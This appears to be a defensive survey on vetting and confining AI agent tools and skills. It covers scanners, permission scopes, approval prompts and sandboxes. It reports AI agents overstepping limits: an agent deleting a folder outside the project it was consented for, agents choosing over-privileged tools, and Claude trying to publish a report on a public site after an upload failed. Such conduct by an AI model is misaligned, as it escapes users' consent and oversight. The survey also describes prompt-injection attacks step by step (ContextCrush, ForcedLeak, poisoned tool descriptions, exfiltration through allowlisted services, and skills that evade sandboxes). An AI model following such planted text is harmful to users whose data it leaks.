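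Most of the real skills that SkillDetonate missed contained a malicious instruction that the agent read but didn't follow. That protects that agent's users, but a different agent might follow the instruction. In other cases the attacker's server had gone offline, or the skill needed an account that the sandbox didn't have. A few runs exceeded the 15-minute time limit. Ji and colleagues suggest repeating the runs with differently worded requests and providing simulated services. They also warn that a skill might detect the sandbox and avoid malicious behaviour there.

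The 87% detection rate is probably an overestimate. The researchers began with 703 real skills and left out 81 whose effects they couldn't reproduce in a single Linux sandbox. A platform with the same sandbox would presumably miss those skills too, and if all 81 count as misses, the detection rate falls to about 77%. The researchers argue instead that 87% is a minimum, because the excluded skills failed for engineering reasons. The ClawHavoc malware ran on Windows and Mac computers, so a marketplace would need test machines for those systems as well.

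A sandbox run becomes more useful alongside other evidence. Truong-Le and colleagues gave a language model different evidence about the same 80 malicious and 60 harmless skills:

| Evidence given to the model | Malicious skills detected | Harmless skills flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The skill's contents | 54 of 80 | 21 of 60 |
| Contents and pattern-rule findings | 28 of 80 | 3 of 60 |
| Contents and sandbox record | 63 of 80 | 5 of 60 |
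| All three | 68 of 80 | 5 of 60 |

The sandbox record helped the model most. Pattern-rule findings alone made the model too reluctant to call anything malicious, but adding them to the sandbox record produced five more correct detections. In these runs, the agent in the sandbox skipped dangerous steps and noted what the skill had asked for, so the record could include attacks it never carried out. This partly addresses the problem of agents that refuse. But the sample is small, and many of the "harmless" skills came from a public list that nobody had checked for security.

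### Testing for developers' mistakes

A tool can also be dangerous because its developer was careless, in which case there is no malicious code to find. *MCP Pitfall Lab* (Hao and Tan, 2026) tests for this. It gives an agent a task, such as handling email, and exposes it to an attack through a poisoned tool description, a second malicious server or an image containing instructions. It then checks the record of tool calls for actual harm, such as private mail sent to the attacker, because the agent's own account may omit or misdescribe what it did.

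Over 2,579 runs with four models, 31.9% of the attacks succeeded. Images worked best, at 38.7%, and poisoned descriptions worked least often, at 22.6%.

Hao and Tan looked for six mistakes. An automated check of a server's definitions and settings can find four of them:

- a description that sets policy, for example by telling the agent always to send results to a certain place
- a free-text field for something sensitive, such as a recipient or web address
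- no log of high-risk actions
- no check by the server itself on high-risk inputs

The other two involve data moving between tools, so they show up only in a record of a run. In one, the agent forwards content from a tool that reads untrusted material to a tool that can send or publish it. In the other, text in an image controls a tool call.

The automated check scored 0.727 on F1, a measure that combines the share of real problems found with the share of warnings that were correct, where 1 is perfect. After the researchers strengthened the servers, findings fell from 27 to 16. A platform could use such a test to confirm that a developer has fixed a reported problem. It should also repeat the attacks, because a server can pass the check and still be vulnerable.

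### Writing the description from the code

Scanners try to recognise a bad tool description. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TRUSTDESC*, propose discarding the developer's description altogether and writing a new one from the tool's code. Their system works in three stages:

1. It finds the code that the tool can actually reach when an agent calls it and removes the rest. This matters because one server often holds many tools that share code.
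2. A language model describes what the remaining code does. The system first deletes the developer's comments and shortens long names, since either could contain misleading text.
3. An agent tests the description by carrying out tasks with the tool, and the system removes any statement that turns out to be false.

The last stage corrected the model's claim that a spreadsheet tool adds a missing equals sign to a formula. When an agent tried a formula without one, the tool returned an error, so the system replaced the claim with a warning that the sign is required.

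A description written this way would defeat Invariant Labs' calculator attack, because the calculator's code only adds two numbers. Ye and colleagues tried the system on seven published examples of tool poisoning, including two poisoned tools called `add`, and none of the harmful or misleading text survived. A scanner looking for hidden commands would probably miss two of the seven, because they contained no instructions and only praised the tool so that agents would choose it.

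The new descriptions also worked slightly better in normal use. On 208 tasks using 52 tools from 12 MCP servers, agents completed 87.7% with the new descriptions and 84.1% with the developers' own. With Gemini 3 Flash, each description cost 1.3 cents and took 26 seconds to write.

The spreadsheet tool shows that a poor description can be a security problem even when the developer is honest. Its code blocked certain unsafe formulas, but its description didn't mention this. When the tool blocked one, the agent wrote the same formula with another tool that had no such check. With the new description, the agent could reject the request before calling either tool.

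TRUSTDESC has two large limits. It assumes that the code isn't malicious, so a platform would still have to scan it. It also needs access to the code, which rules out remote servers unless their developers share it. Ye and colleagues had to drop eight of the 20 servers they first picked at random, because those eight were remote or needed paid accounts. Even if a remote server's developer provided source code, the platform couldn't easily confirm that the server was running it. For remote servers, a platform can still use TRUSTDESC's third stage to test claims in the developer's description, but only those whose effects are visible from outside.

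### Why one scanner gets such different scores

Published detection rates are a poor guide to how a scanner will perform on a particular platform. Cisco's skill scanner appears in four recent studies. One of them, *MaliciousSkillBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), combines skills from 13 public sources. The table gives the results for undisguised skills.

| Study | How the scanner was set up | Malicious skills detected | Harmless skills flagged |
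| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ji and colleagues | No language model | 98.6% | 2% |
| *MalSkillBench* | No language model | 35.6% | 9.6% |
| *MalSkillBench* | With GPT-5.4 mini | 92.7% | 36.6% |
| Truong-Le and colleagues | No language model, any alert counts | 91% | 55% |
| Truong-Le and colleagues | With a small Qwen model | 85% | 67% |
| *MaliciousSkillBench* | No language model, only serious alerts count | 2.5% | 1.1% |

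Some of the variation comes from the settings. A platform that acts on every alert will catch more attacks and reject more honest developers than one that acts only on serious alerts. In the last row, the scanner also received only each skill's main instruction file, so it couldn't find anything in the scripts.

The choice of malicious skills affects a scanner's score just as much. Ji and colleagues' 98.6% is for real skills from a collection in which two accounts had published 81% of the entries. A scanner that recognises one big campaign will do very well on such a collection. Researchers generated most of the malicious skills in *MalSkillBench* to cover many kinds of attack. VirusTotal detected 21.6% of all the malicious skills in that benchmark, but its rate on the real ones alone was 66 percentage points higher, which moved it from near the bottom of the ranking to the top.

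The choice of harmless skills can also distort a test's results. Wang, Liu and colleagues trained a simple classifier to recognise malicious skills by their words. When the training and test skills came from the same sources, it wrongly flagged 9.4% of the harmless ones. On skills from sources not used in training, it still detected 95.6% of the malicious ones but wrongly flagged 62.4% of the harmless ones, apparently because it had learned to treat an unfamiliar writing style as a sign of malice. None of the detectors in the study combined a high detection rate with few false alarms on the new sources.

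A platform should test a scanner on tools previously submitted to the platform, using the settings it intends to use, and should include plenty of ordinary tools in the test.

### What a 2% false-alarm rate means for reviewers

Even a good scanner can produce mostly false alarms if malicious tools are rare. Suppose a marketplace receives 10,000 submissions and uses a scanner that detects 87% of malicious tools and flags 2% of harmless ones, roughly as SkillDetonate did. If 1% of the submissions are malicious:

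- The scanner flags 87 of the 100 malicious tools and misses 13.
- It also flags 198 of the 9,900 harmless tools.

About seven in ten of the 285 alerts are false. If 12% of submissions were malicious, the share Koi found in its first audit of ClawHub, the same scanner would flag 1,044 of 1,200 malicious tools and 176 of 8,800 harmless ones, so 86% of the alerts would be true.

In general, if a share *p* of submissions is malicious, the detection rate is *d* and the false-alarm rate is *f*, the share of alerts that are true is

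*dp* / (*dp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

This scanner raises as many false alerts as true ones when about 2.2% of submissions are malicious. Liu, Chen and colleagues confirmed only 0.16% of the skills they indexed as malicious. At that rate, the scanner would raise about 14 true alerts for every 200 false ones.

Most scanners raise more false alarms than this. The next table shows the same calculation for four scanners that *MalSkillBench* tested on 3,944 malicious and 4,000 harmless skills.

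| Scanner | True alerts at 1% malicious | False alerts at 1% malicious | Share of alerts true at 1% | Share of alerts true at 12% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sentry, with language model | 98 | 2,319 | 4% | 36% |
| Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard | 87 | 1,535 | 5% | 43% |
| Snyk Agent Scan | 29 | 203 | 12% | 66% |
| VirusTotal | 22 | 10 | 69% | 97% |
| SkillDetonate, from Ji and colleagues | 87 | 198 | 31% | 86% |

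The figures in SkillDetonate's row are less certain than they look. The 2% false-alarm rate comes from three alarms among 150 harmless samples, which seem to be 50 synthetic skills in three forms each. With so few samples, the true rate could plausibly be between 0.4% and nearly 6%. If 1% of submissions were malicious, that would mean about 40 to 570 false alerts. The 87% rate comes from a different set of skills, and no one has measured both rates on the same real submissions.

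When malicious tools are rare, an alert is a good reason to delay a listing but a poor reason to reject it. In the 1% example, a marketplace that automatically refused every flagged tool would turn away 198 honest developers to stop 87 dishonest ones. Automatic refusal is easier to defend when 12% of tools are malicious, though the 176 honest developers whose tools were flagged would still need a way to appeal.

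The number of alerts also determines how many reviewers a platform needs. If each alert takes half an hour to review, 285 alerts take about 140 hours. Sentry's 2,417 alerts would take over 1,200 hours and uncover only 11 more malicious tools. Reviewers who find nothing wrong in 24 of every 25 cases will probably start to approve flagged tools without looking closely. Koc and colleagues cite earlier research in which software engineers routinely ignored or suppressed warnings from their tools.

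A second automated check can reduce the work. If a marketplace ran Sentry first and then ran SkillDetonate on whatever Sentry flagged, about 86 true alerts and 46 false ones would remain in the 1% example. This assumes that the two checks make unrelated mistakes, which is optimistic because both may wrongly flag an unusual but legitimate tool. The first check should have a high detection rate, because the second examines only the tools that the first one flags.

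Human review of alerts doesn't catch malicious tools that no scanner flagged. In the 1% example, about one in 750 of the tools that pass is malicious. In the 12% example, it is one in 56 with the same scanner, even though most of its alerts are correct. A clean scan is therefore weakest as evidence of safety during a large campaign, when users need that evidence most. Reviewers should also examine a random sample of the tools that passed, and look closely at any that can do serious damage, such as those that delete files or send messages.

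Such a sample would also help a platform estimate what share of its submissions are malicious, which it needs to interpret its alerts. That share can jump when a campaign begins, so a sudden rise in alerts is a reason to look for a common publisher or a shared download address.

Reviewers can work faster if an alert comes with evidence. If it is labelled only "suspicious network activity", they have to repeat the investigation, but a record that a script read the SSH key and sent it to a named address may let them decide in minutes. Tenable installs submissions in an isolated environment, using only the documented steps, and reports anything that differs from the documentation. Developers must fix serious security failures before Tenable promotes their tools, while reviewers can accept lesser problems if they write down why. Each review applies to one exact version of the code, and Tenable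 requires a new one after any material change, because a developer can replace the contents after a clean scan. Tenable hasn't published detection rates, and its registry had only a little over 100 listings when it described the process, so it isn't clear how well this would work on a marketplace the size of ClawHub.

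## Deciding what a tool may do

A listed tool can't do anything for a user until someone connects it to an agent, which takes several decisions. Pinewall, the invented task-list company, has a server that passed review with four tools: `search_tasks`, `create_task`, `update_task` and `delete_task`. The user or their organisation chooses which of the four the agent can see. The user then signs in and approves a set of permission scopes, which limit what anyone holding the resulting credential can do in the account. After that, the host needs rules for individual calls that let some run automatically and make others wait for the user's confirmation.

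These limits can't replace one another. If the user hides `delete_task` but approves a scope that allows deletion, the agent has no tool for deleting tasks, but anyone who steals the credential can still delete all of them.

### Which tools to enable

Someone who just wants a weekly report of open tasks needs only `search_tasks`. Switching off the other three tools prevents the agent from deleting something by mistake. If the host also removes their descriptions from the model's context, any instructions hidden in those descriptions can't affect how the model uses other tools.

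Leaving a powerful tool enabled just in case is risky, because agents don't reliably choose the weakest tool that will do the job. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test with 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 agents picked an over-privileged tool more than 30% of the time. Few users seem to restrict tools themselves. About 17% of GitHub's users had turned on its read-only mode by March 2026, according to Model Context Protocol.

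Enabling a tool usually permits every possible use of it. Common agent frameworks control which tools an agent sees but don't by default check whether a particular call is authorised, as *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) found. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) separates five places where a host could set limits:

- the tools that the agent can see
- whether the current step needs the tool
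- the arguments, such as a recipient, file path or amount
- how much data the tool returns to the model
- how much authority a helper agent gets when the main agent hands it part of a task

A limit on arguments would let the agent delete only the task that the user named. Hosts already do something like this for their own functions. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Code's default mode and Cursor apply fairly detailed permissions to built-in capabilities, but offer only "allow once" or "always allow" when the same capability comes from an MCP server.

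### Which account scopes to grant

An OAuth scope allows a kind of operation, such as sending email, regardless of the task. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) identifies this as the main reason agents get too much access. For example, a user who wants an agent to send one invoice to one accountant has to let it send any email to anyone. The mail service can't distinguish the intended message from any other that the scope allows.

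Connectors have also requested more permissions than their tools could use. *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) compared the permissions that ChatGPT's and Claude's connectors requested with the smallest set that would support the tools they offered. The table shows the number of operations each set allows.

| Connector | ChatGPT, requested | ChatGPT, needed | Claude, requested | Claude, needed |
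| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gmail | 50 | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| Google Calendar | 12 | 5 | 15 | 15 |
| Google file storage | 27 | 27 | 45 | 27 |
| Notion | 32 | 13 | 32 | 29 |
| Dropbox | 44 | 25 | – | – |

Six of the nine connectors requested more access than their tools needed. ChatGPT's Gmail and Calendar connectors could change and delete messages and events, although OpenAI advertised them as read-only. Both companies may have changed their connectors since. A reviewer can compare the requested scopes with the tool list for any new tool, because both are visible before anyone connects it.

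Sometimes there is no single smallest set of scopes that is sufficient for a task. Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, calls one set smaller than another only if the other allows everything it allows and more. By that definition, two sets can both be sufficient without either being smaller than the other. For example, an agent needs one of two scopes to read the details of a project in Google's BigQuery database service. `bigquery` allows 286 operations across 10 services, including changes to data. `cloud-platform.read-only` allows 565 operations across 27 services, but only for reading. The better choice depends on whether the organisation is more worried about damage or disclosure.

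Xu found such ties in about 30% to 33% of tasks built from Microsoft Graph, the interface to Microsoft's business services, and in 3.2% of tasks built from Google's interfaces. He generated the tasks from the companies' published permission tables, so the percentages don't measure how often real users face the choice.

A numerical risk score doesn't settle these ties. Microsoft gives almost every Graph permission a privilege level from 1 to 4. Either `Directory.ReadWrite.All` or `DelegatedPermissionGrant.ReadWrite.All` is sufficient to list and create permission grants, and both are at level 4, but the first reaches 355 endpoints and the second reaches 11. Language models are an imperfect guide too. Six frontier models made 1,708 choices among permission sets that Xu offered them, and in 22.1% of them another option was at least as good on all four of his measures of risk. Xu recommends showing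 the alternatives to whoever approves the request, which seems sensible for an administrator but is probably too much for someone connecting a calendar.

An agent that needed write access for one step may keep it for the rest of the session, a problem that *CreepScope* (2026) sets out to measure. The protocol recommends starting with few scopes and asking for more when a task requires them. This keeps the initial grant small, but access can widen later.

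### How hosts turn labels into rules

When an agent calls a tool, the host has to decide whether to ask the user first. It can base this decision on four annotations that the developer may attach to the tool. The defaults in the Model Context Protocol are pessimistic, so a host should treat an unlabelled tool as if it could do damage.

| Annotation | Meaning when true | Default | What a host can do with it |
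| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool doesn't change anything | False | Run the call without asking |
| `destructiveHint` | The tool may delete or overwrite, as well as add | True | Warn the user and ask |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating the same call has no further effect | False | Retry after a failure |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool deals with outside people, sites or systems | True | Treat the result as possibly hostile text |

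Claude applies a simple version of these rules to connectors. According to Anthropic, read-only tools can run without confirmation for each call, while destructive tools always require it. Pinewall's `search_tasks` can therefore run without a prompt, but `delete_task` and `update_task` need confirmation. `update_task` counts as destructive because it can overwrite a due date that isn't recorded elsewhere.

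How to label `create_task` is less clear. Under the protocol's definition, it is a write that only adds data, so a developer can truthfully set `destructiveHint` to false. Anthropic asks for the destructive label on any tool that modifies or deletes data, and adding a task may or may not count as modifying data. OpenAI's *Plugins* requires developers to label any tool that sends data outside the current environment as a write action, so that the host can ask for confirmation. How a host should interpret the labels therefore depends on which of these conventions the developer followed.

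The larger problem is that the developer supplies the annotations, which may be false. During the original review, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, asked how a host could use an annotation it can't trust. The protocol requires hosts to treat annotations as untrusted unless they trust the server. In practice, the MCP project reported in March 2026, most hosts trust a server simply because the user installed it.

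A developer gains nothing by falsely labeling a harmless tool as destructive, so a host can accept warning labels from any developer. The host needs evidence only for labels that turn off a safeguard. Directories collect some of that evidence at submission. OpenAI asks developers to justify each label, and Anthropic's tests of Verified connectors could expose a "read-only" tool that visibly changes something. These checks should catch most honest mistakes, but not a server that behaves well only during the review.

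Scopes are a firmer check than a tool's label when the connected service belongs to someone other than the tool's developer. If a mail connector holds only a read scope, the mail service will refuse to delete a message, however the tool is labeled. A platform could accept `readOnlyHint` with little worry when the scopes are also read-only, and keep asking the user for approval when they aren't. Read-only scopes don't stop the tool's server from copying what it reads.

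### Safe permissions that are dangerous together

Labels and scopes describe each tool separately, but data theft often involves several tools used together. The programmer Simon Willison calls it the "lethal trifecta" when an agent can read private data, takes in untrusted text and can send information out. An attacker who controls any of that text can try to make the agent fetch the private data and send it out.

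An attack called ContextCrush works this way, as Help Net Security's *One in four MCP servers opens AI agent security to code execution* describes:

1. A developer asks the coding agent Cursor for help with a programming task.
2. The agent fetches documentation for a code library through a service called Context7. An attacker has planted instructions in it.
3. Following the instructions, the agent reads files on the developer's machine.
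4. The agent copies the contents into a GitHub issue that the attacker controls.

A reviewer could reasonably approve every tool in this chain. Fetching documentation and reading files are read-only. Creating a GitHub issue only adds something, so the tool's developer could truthfully mark it as non-destructive. Because stealing data doesn't destroy anything, a host that asked for confirmation only before destructive calls would let the whole theft run without a prompt.

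A tool that sends data out can also be hard to recognise, because it may seem only to read. In another attack, ForcedLeak, someone submitted a web form containing instructions, which became a record in a company's Salesforce system. When an employee asked Salesforce's agent to process the record, the agent looked up sensitive records and leaked them through the address of an image. Loading an image sends its address to another computer, and the address can contain data. Any tool that can open an arbitrary web address should therefore count as one that can send data.

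In 2026, the security company Noma examined hundreds of popular MCP servers and skills for eight kinds of risky capability. Half of the MCP servers that could communicate externally also took in untrusted input and had access to sensitive data. About one in four servers exposed agents to code execution, and the most common risk overall was the ability to change data. A typical company had well over a hundred high-risk tools connected to its agents.

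The "half" applies only to servers that can send data out, not to all servers. Noma also counted capabilities, which aren't evidence of attacks. But the figure probably understates users' actual exposure, because Noma looked for all three parts within a single server's tools. Users routinely connect several servers at once, and a mail server, a web reader and a chat server can together form the combination even if none has it alone.

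The most direct defence is to withhold one of three things from the agent: private data, untrusted text, or a way to send data out. An agent that answers questions from public documentation, for example, doesn't need the user's private files. Where a job needs all three, the host can track the session. Once the agent has read both private data and untrusted text, the host blocks any call that could send data out, or asks the user first. Noyan's *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* proposes writing these prohibited combinations into company policy, setting an upper limit on access for each role, and using a classifier to narrow access to the current task.

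To do this, hosts have to classify the tools themselves, because none of the four annotations identifies a tool that reads private data. Five proposals for new annotations were open in March 2026, including one on trust and sensitivity from GitHub and OpenAI. Tracking the session also causes some unnecessary interruptions. Most people want a mail agent to read outside emails and reply to them, and that involves all three parts.

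Restricting where a tool can send data offers limited protection. *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* (2026) points out that a check on each call can't detect sensitive content sent as an ordinary argument to a permitted destination. Almost any programmer would permit GitHub, for example, so sensitive content could still be sent there.

### Software that sets the limits

Few users could write a good set of permissions for every task, so researchers have tried to generate them. Zhu and colleagues built MiniScope to do this. *AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2025) and *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) took different approaches. PAuth, introduced in *Beyond OAuth*, and ConLeash, from Li and colleagues, followed in 2026.

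| System | Who writes the policy | What enforces it | Effect on attacks | Cost to useful work |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MiniScope, from Zhu and colleagues | A solver, from OAuth scopes, with the user's approval | A check before each call | Not measured | 1–6% more time, plus confirmations for 18–60% of simulated Gmail requests |
| AgentBound, from Bühler and colleagues | Language models, from the server's code, with the user's approval when the server runs | A container around the server | Stopped 8 of 14 test servers' attacks, and part of another's | 0.6 ms of delay, with no test of task completion |
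| Progent, from Shi and colleagues | A language model, from the user's request | A fixed check of each call | Success fell from 39.9% to 1.0% on one benchmark and from 70.3% to 3.9% on another | Little or no loss of completed tasks |
| PAuth, from *Beyond OAuth* | Software, from the user's request | A layer between agent and tools | Blocked every hostile call tested | Allowed every legitimate task tested |
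| ConLeash, from Li and colleagues | The user, by choosing among suggested limits | Fixed rules, after a language model classifies the call | Caught 95.5% of calls that went beyond earlier consent | Interrupted 1.7% of harmless calls unnecessarily |

The table doesn't rank these systems because they solve different problems. Only AgentBound restricts what a malicious server's own code can do. The others limit the calls an agent makes. This helps when planted text misleads the agent or the agent makes a mistake, but a malicious server can still misuse whatever it receives in a permitted call.

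MiniScope takes the agent's plan and finds the least permissive set of scopes that covers every planned call. It asks the user to approve any new scopes, then blocks calls outside the approved set. When Zhu and colleagues had language models choose the scopes instead, commercial models found the best set only 70% to 83% of the time, and open models 20% to 34%, which is a good reason to leave this step to a solver. MiniScope can't prevent misuse within an approved scope. If the user has allowed the agent to send email, an attacker could get it to send a message too.

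AgentBound works more like the permissions on an Android phone. Each local server gets a list of the capabilities it may use, such as reading files or contacting named websites, and a container (a form of sandbox) blocks the rest. Language models wrote these lists for 296 popular servers. About 83% of the servers needed the network and 74% needed to read files, so at least 57% needed both, which are two capabilities used in data theft. The container reduces this risk by restricting each server to named sites and folders.

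Bühler and colleagues asked the developers of 96 servers to check the capability lists, and about three-quarters never replied. They report that those who did reply judged 80.9% of the lists correct, apparently based on 17 acceptances and 4 rejections. A comparison with lists that two of the researchers wrote by hand is more informative. In that comparison, 28 of 48 lists matched exactly, and most of the errors were missing capabilities, which would break a tool without exposing the user. AgentBound stopped a fake Google Maps server from contacting the attacker's address. It couldn't stop a poisoned time-zone tool whose description contained instructions for the agent to redirect cryptocurrency payments, because the payment tool stayed within its permissions.

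Progent handles that kind of attack better because its rules cover arguments and change during the task. Suppose a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. The policy at first allows only a search for that email. The list requires reading recent mail and posting a summary to Slack, so a language model proposes allowing the tools for both. Once the agent learns the user's Slack name, the model narrows the posting rule to that recipient. One of the emails contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger, but no rule allows sending email, so Progent blocks the call.

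A separate program compares each new policy *P′* with the old policy *P*. If *A*(*P*) is the set of calls that *P* allows, the new policy takes effect automatically only when

*A*(*P′*) ⊆ *A*(*P*),

meaning that it allows nothing new. Anything else needs approval. In tests on AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants instructions in emails, web pages and other content, only 6% of updates needed it.

Shi and colleagues simulated a careless user who accepted every expansion, so the fall in attack success from 39.9% to 1.0% came mostly from the policy-writing model's refusal to add harmful rules, not from that approval step. When a person reviewed the initial policy and every expansion, no attack succeeded. On the second benchmark, ASB, most of the remaining failures involved malicious tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones, which is a concern for a marketplace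 with many similar tools. The main tests used GPT-4o, which is far more vulnerable than current models. With Claude Sonnet 4, the attacks succeeded 6.8% of the time without Progent and 0.5% with it.

PAuth's perfect score suggests only that the approach works on known test cases. PAuth derives permissions from the wording of the user's request, but *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* warns that requests can be ambiguous and that a manipulated request may call for excessive permissions.

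ConLeash is the most relevant to the "always allow" button. Li and colleagues collected 50 real sessions from six developers and marked 291 calls that went beyond what the user had agreed to. "Always allow" would have caught none of them, because it stops checking after the first approval. In one session, an agent working in a folder called `projectA` later deleted a folder in `projectB`. ConLeash would have asked the user about that deletion, since their consent covered only `projectA`. However, a language model needs about 4.7 seconds to classify each call unless the host prepares the answers in advance, and Li and colleagues assume that servers are honest.

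### What a confirmation prompt should show

Most of these systems, including AgentBound, can end up asking the user something, and the answer is only as good as the question. Here are two prompts that Pinewall's users might see before the same call:

- "Allow Pinewall to use `delete_task`?"
- "Delete the task 'Book venue' from the list 'Spring launch'? Four other people use this list. You can't undo this."

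The second names the object, the people affected and the consequence. If a call sends data, the prompt should also show what will be sent and to whom. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which studied how software practitioners make these decisions, recommends showing whether an action is recoverable and saving the strongest warnings for actions that aren't.

Most permission prompts don't give users enough information to judge a request. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), hosts usually show a raw command on a single line, and some show only a request for permission. A raw command may not help even an expert. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever code is in the file. That study examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files, and user review played a part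 in 105. Users had approved actions automatically in 80 of those, and the prompt didn't tell them enough in 31.

The host should write the approval prompt itself, using the actual arguments of the call. MCP also lets a server ask the user a question, and *Model Context Protocol* gives "Delete 3 files?" as an example. This is useful when a server needs to check something, but a malicious server can ask about three files and then delete thirty.

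### Approval by habit

Even a good permission prompt fails if users have stopped reading prompts. Of the 16 people in Li and colleagues' user study, only 3 said they read prompts carefully, and 13 said they used "always allow" just to make prompts go away. Users approve 97% of permission requests in Claude Code, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That figure alone does little to show that users approve requests without reading them, since most requests are harmless and deserve approval.

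Anthropic's experiment is stronger evidence. The company hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and fell to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers worked in an environment made for the study, where none of their own code was at risk, so they may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic also had a product to promote. Still, the drop over the session is hard to explain without fatigue, and it matches the older warning research that *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites.

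People do consider some approval requests carefully. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it proposes, compared with 3% of individual requests. A plan is easier to judge because it describes the whole job in terms the user understands and arrives before the work begins. But approving a plan can't cover what happens if the agent reads a planted instruction halfway through, so a host that relies on plans still has to check that each call fits the approved plan.

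### Asking less often

Anthropic's alternative is auto mode, in which a language model reviews each risky action and blocks those that seem destructive or go beyond what the user asked for. Anthropic made it the default for new Claude Code sessions on Pro, Max and Team plans in August 2026, and announced in October that most Claude apps would follow. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the reviewing model receives the user's messages and the agent's calls, but not the results of tools or the agent's own explanations. Text planted in a tool's result therefore can't reach the reviewer directly, and the agent's explanations can't influence its decision. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

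In the experiment with testers, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. It stopped 800 that a person had approved, while people stopped only 6 that it had allowed. It did worse on subtler cases in an earlier evaluation, missing 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted, usually because it took a vague request as permission. It wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary calls. Anthropic acknowledges that someone who carefully reads every prompt may lose some safety by switching to auto mode.

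Auto mode judges whether an action is inherently dangerous, while ConLeash checks whether it exceeds the user's earlier consent. When Li and colleagues replayed their 50 sessions through auto mode, it caught 6 of the 291 calls that exceeded that consent. Deleting a local folder, for example, usually isn't inherently dangerous, even if the user hasn't agreed to it. Anthropic's checklist for connector developers still says that destructive tools always trigger a prompt, and doesn't mention auto mode. A developer or administrator who depends on that prompt should test whether it still appears.

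Offering narrower choices is another way to reduce interruptions. When an agent is about to email a report, ConLeash lets the user allow sending certain files to certain recipients, and asks again if the agent tries anything else. In the user study, people chose a lasting permission in 46.3% of decisions with ConLeash, compared with 13.3% with ordinary prompts, and ConLeash allowed 41.9% of calls based on earlier answers. The study had only 16 participants and short tasks, so it can't show whether people would keep choosing carefully for months.

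Users can also state rules in advance, such as "only send emails to @acme.com addresses". ConLeash enforced 45 of the 48 rules that participants wrote, but failed on vague ones like "don't touch my photos". Michael and Roesner, who reviewed 21 proposals and 5 commercial agents, caution that a permission set in advance may not suit a later situation (their review is cited in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, 2026).

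A platform can reasonably let calls labeled read-only run if the tool's scopes match the label, leave routine changes to an automated check, and prompt the user only for calls that can't be undone or that send private data to a new recipient. This should keep prompts few enough that people read them.

A host that refuses an action has to block every route to it. *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that agents are designed to look for another way when a user denies a request. At Anthropic, Claude once failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. Auto mode stopped the attempt, which a rule covering only the upload tool would have missed.

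## Confining a tool while it runs

Review misses some harmful tools, and users approve some harmful calls, so a platform needs barriers that still work after both mistakes. Four kinds are common, and most work better on code running on the user's machine than on code running on a remote server.

| Barrier | A harm it stops | A harm it doesn't stop | Use against a remote server |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
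| Container or restricted process | A calculator's code reads the user's SSH key | A file tool ruins files in a folder it may change | None, because the code runs elsewhere |
| Limits on files and network destinations | A maps tool sends data to an unknown address | A tool hides data in a request to a permitted service | None once the server has the data |
| Credentials kept out of the tool's reach | A tool copies a key and uses it months later | A tool misuses an account while it is connected | Protects keys to other services |
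| Gateway that checks and logs calls | The agent calls a forbidden tool or writes to a forbidden recipient | Local code opens a file without making a call | Checks what goes out and what comes back |

### Sandboxes for local code

A local MCP server normally has the same file access as the user. *My Credentials, Please* (2026) points out that neither the host's approval prompt nor running the server as a separate process limits which paths the server can reach. For example, a user might approve a call to summarise one report, and the code behind it could read the whole home folder.

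A container gives a program its own restricted view of files, network and settings. Bühler and colleagues tested their container system, AgentBound, with a server written to steal an SSH key:

- Without a container, the server read the key and sent it out.
- In a container with no network access, it read the key but couldn't send it.
- In a container without access to the key file, it couldn't read the key.

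Withholding the file is the safest of these settings. A server that has read a key but has no network access could still put the key in its reply to the agent, and the agent may have another tool that can send it out.

*Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) recommends running every MCP server in a container or virtual machine. The server should be able to write only to named folders and contact only approved addresses, and its memory, disk and processor time should be capped.

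A container's protection depends on how it is implemented. AgentBound's container installs the server's package before it applies its firewall rules, so a malicious installation script could contact any address. It also converts each permitted site name into an IP address. Large hosting services often put many sites behind one address, so permitting one site may also permit unrelated sites at the same address.

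Starting a server in AgentBound took about 90 to 430 milliseconds longer than starting it directly. Hosts usually start a server once per session, so few users would notice the delay.

A container can't prevent damage that a tool can do within its permitted job. AgentBound didn't stop an SQL injection attack (database commands hidden in ordinary input) on a messaging server, because the server needed access to its database. Sandboxes also have flaws. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-64651* (2026), a record from Spain's cybersecurity institute, describes a flaw in software that connects agents to the coding agent OpenCode. Code inside the sandbox could call the host's tools, including those that look up secrets.

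A skill's scripts run through the agent's own command line, so the host has to sandbox every command the agent runs.

### Theft through a permitted destination

A network allowlist stops a tool from sending data to the attacker's own server, but the tool can hide the data in a request to a site on the list. In *Signed, Sealed, Leaked*, Aun, Alhartomi and colleagues (2026) built a tool that reads text from scanned documents. It had a valid signature and did its job. It also kept personnel and board documents from earlier calls and added them to its next request to a text-recognition service, which was on the allowlist but should not have received them.

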